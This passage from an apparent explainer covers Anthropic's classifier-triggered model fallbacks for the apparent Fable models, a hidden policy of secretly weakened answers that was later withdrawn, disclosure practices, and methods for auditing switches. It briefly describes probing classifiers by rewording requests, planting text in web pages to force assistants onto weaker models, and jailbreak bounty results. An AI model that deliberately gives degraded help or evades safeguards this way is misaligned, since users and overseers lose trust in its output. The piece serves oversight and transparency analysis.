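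Anthropic defended the broad launch version by saying that a narrower one would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. It also argued that a missed case could be catastrophic, because Fable could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon.

The 85% figure measures only the drop in fallbacks. If the old classifier switched 1,000 biology requests, the new one would switch about 150, but the figure doesn't show how many of those 150 are harmless or how many dangerous requests now get through. An operator can always reduce fallbacks by raising the cutoff. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful research and dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends, but it did not publish a miss rate with the announcement.

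#### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic now uses fallbacks on several models. The table shows which model answers a flagged request under the current rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Flagged topic | User chose Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | User chose Opus 5.5 | User chose Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
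| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No similar switch |
| Some work on building frontier AI models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No answer | No answer | No answer |

Anthropic's apps show a notice that the model has switched and label the response with the name of the model that answered. The conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the flagged message is still in the conversation.

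A user can turn off the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged". A flagged message then pauses the conversation, and the user can reword the message or send it to a less capable model. This suits someone, such as a researcher comparing models, who would rather have no answer than one from a different model.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web pages and saved memories, so a user can trigger a fallback without typing anything risky. For example, a malware report in a security team's shared folder may cause an assistant that reads it to switch models. Someone could also plant such text in a web page to make readers' assistants switch to a weaker model.

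A false alarm can also cost money. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests it blocked before any output. It now charges for such requests in biology, AI development and reasoning extraction, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It says its false-alarm rates are lowest in those categories. It charges separately for the fallback answer, with a credit for the cost of losing the cache. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 20,000 uncached tokens would add 20 cents to the bill.

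### The limit that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard that didn't switch models. When a classifier detected work on building frontier language models, Fable kept answering, but Anthropic deliberately made its answers less effective. The original system card, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed possible methods such as altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations.

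Anthropic estimated that about 0.03% of traffic would get weakened answers, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would be affected. Companies that train AI models probably send more than average, which would make the share smaller, but it could still be a large part of their work.

Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. But many researchers objected within hours. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limit "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable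 is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics also feared the secrecy would hinder academic research.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised. Flagged requests would instead visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those on cybersecurity and biology. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction altogether.

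#### The case for secrecy, and against it

The statement that Willison quotes also explains why Anthropic had hidden the limit: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust." Someone who sees a notice each time a classifier flags a request can reword the request until the notice disappears. To resist this, the classifier has to flag many similar but harmless requests too. A hidden classifier can be narrower, so it should flag fewer people by mistake. Anthropic warned that false alarms might increase after it made the safeguard visible.

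Hiding a switch makes each false alarm worse. A user who sees a notice can reword the request, try another product or complain. Without a notice, they may spend days building on a weak answer, or conclude that an idea has failed when the problem was the model's poor help. The company also loses information, because users can't report mistaken switches they don't know about. Anthropic's claim that the hidden limit would have "very few false positives" would have been hard for anyone outside the company to check.

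Secrecy may also do little to stop determined attackers. To detect a switch, they can send the same request many times and compare the answers' speed and quality, which ordinary users have no reason to do. A visible safeguard can also be hard to defeat. At Fable's launch, Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of attempts in an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak (a method that reliably gets past the safeguards), though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

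A company can disclose the switch without explaining how to avoid it. The user needs to know which model answered and the broad category of the concern, but not the classifier's score or the words that triggered it. The company can also slow down people who probe the classifier, for example by suspending accounts that trigger it many times.

### What a user needs to know

Useful disclosure has four parts. The response and the logs should name the model that answered, and the notice should give a reason for the switch. Users should be able to challenge a mistake, and to choose no answer over one from a different model. The table compares three companies.

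| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answering model** | Codex gives notice of a fallback, and its logs name the model. ChatGPT named it on request in September 2025 | Apps label the response. The API names the model in its response data | Buyers should check that it appears for every turn |
| **Reason** | Codex can cite cyber-abuse risk. The API returns an error code | The API can give a category for a blocked request | The mode shows the general priority, not why a turn went to one model |
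| **Challenge** | Contact support, or apply to Daybreak | Reword the request, send feedback, or apply to a verification programme | Change the mode or the model |
| **One model or no answer** | The API returns an error when it blocks a request. Codex may reroute it | A setting in the apps. The API doesn't switch unless the developer turns fallbacks on | Developers can choose a single model instead of the router |

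Cursor's router switches models for quality and cost, so a developer who chooses it has already agreed to switching. A notice about each switch is therefore less urgent, but a developer who finds a bug still needs to know which model wrote the code.

Anthropic's disclosure is the most complete of the three, but developers have to read the response data carefully. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that a marker normally shows where one model took over from another, but later turns in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model without a marker. Developers should instead check the usage.iterations field, which records the models used for each turn. In the guide's example of a successful automatic fallback, the response names both models but not the category of concern, so a developer who wants to show users the reason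 may have to handle the blocked request and the retry separately.

Telling the user about a switch is harder when several agents share the work. If one agent triggers a classifier, only that agent moves to the fallback model, and the others stay on Fable. The finished work then comes from two models, which a single label on the final answer would hide.

Switches can also happen at two levels, in the router and at the model's provider. Suppose Cursor's router picks Fable for a debugging task and calls it through Anthropic's API. If a classifier flags the task, Cursor gets a refusal, or an answer from Opus if Cursor has turned on fallbacks. Only Cursor can then tell the developer what happened. If its records still list Fable as the model that answered, the router will also count Opus's answer towards Fable's performance. Score matrices can contain the same error, because some of the answers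 in a biology test of Fable may come from Opus. The matrix should record both the model requested and the model that answered.

### Detecting a switch from outside

A user who gets no label can look for other evidence. The Codex subscriber first noticed a change in speed, which is a weak clue because any model slows down when its servers are busy. The logs showed which model had responded, but only because OpenAI had recorded the true model name in them.

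Chauvin and colleagues' hourly checks for changed models don't depend on the provider's labels, but they always send the same harmless prompts, such as the letter "x". A safety fallback affects only flagged requests, and these prompts will never trigger a cybersecurity classifier. An endpoint could therefore pass every check while sending all questions about malware to another model.

To find a safety fallback, an auditor has to include material that the safety classifier flags. The auditor can start a conversation with a legitimate question that is likely to trigger the classifier, then add a short question that the two models tend to answer differently. Suppose the requested model answers "yes" 90% of the time and the suspected fallback 40% of the time. The auditor runs ten separate copies of the conversation and concludes that the requested model answered if at least seven say "yes". The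 auditor would then wrongly accuse the provider of switching models about 1% of the time and miss a switch in all ten copies about 5% of the time.

The auditor first needs to measure both models' answers to the same conversation without a switch, which may be impossible if the classifier always triggers one. The test also works only if the switch lasts until the test question. If the system chooses a model for each message, the flagged material and the test question must be in the same message. Repeated questions about malware may also get the auditor's account suspended.

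Secretly weakening a model, as Anthropic first planned to do with Fable, would be even harder to detect, because the same model would still be answering and Anthropic expected its behaviour to change very little outside frontier AI development. An auditor would have to compare the model's work in that area with the work of an unrestricted copy, which ordinary customers don't have.
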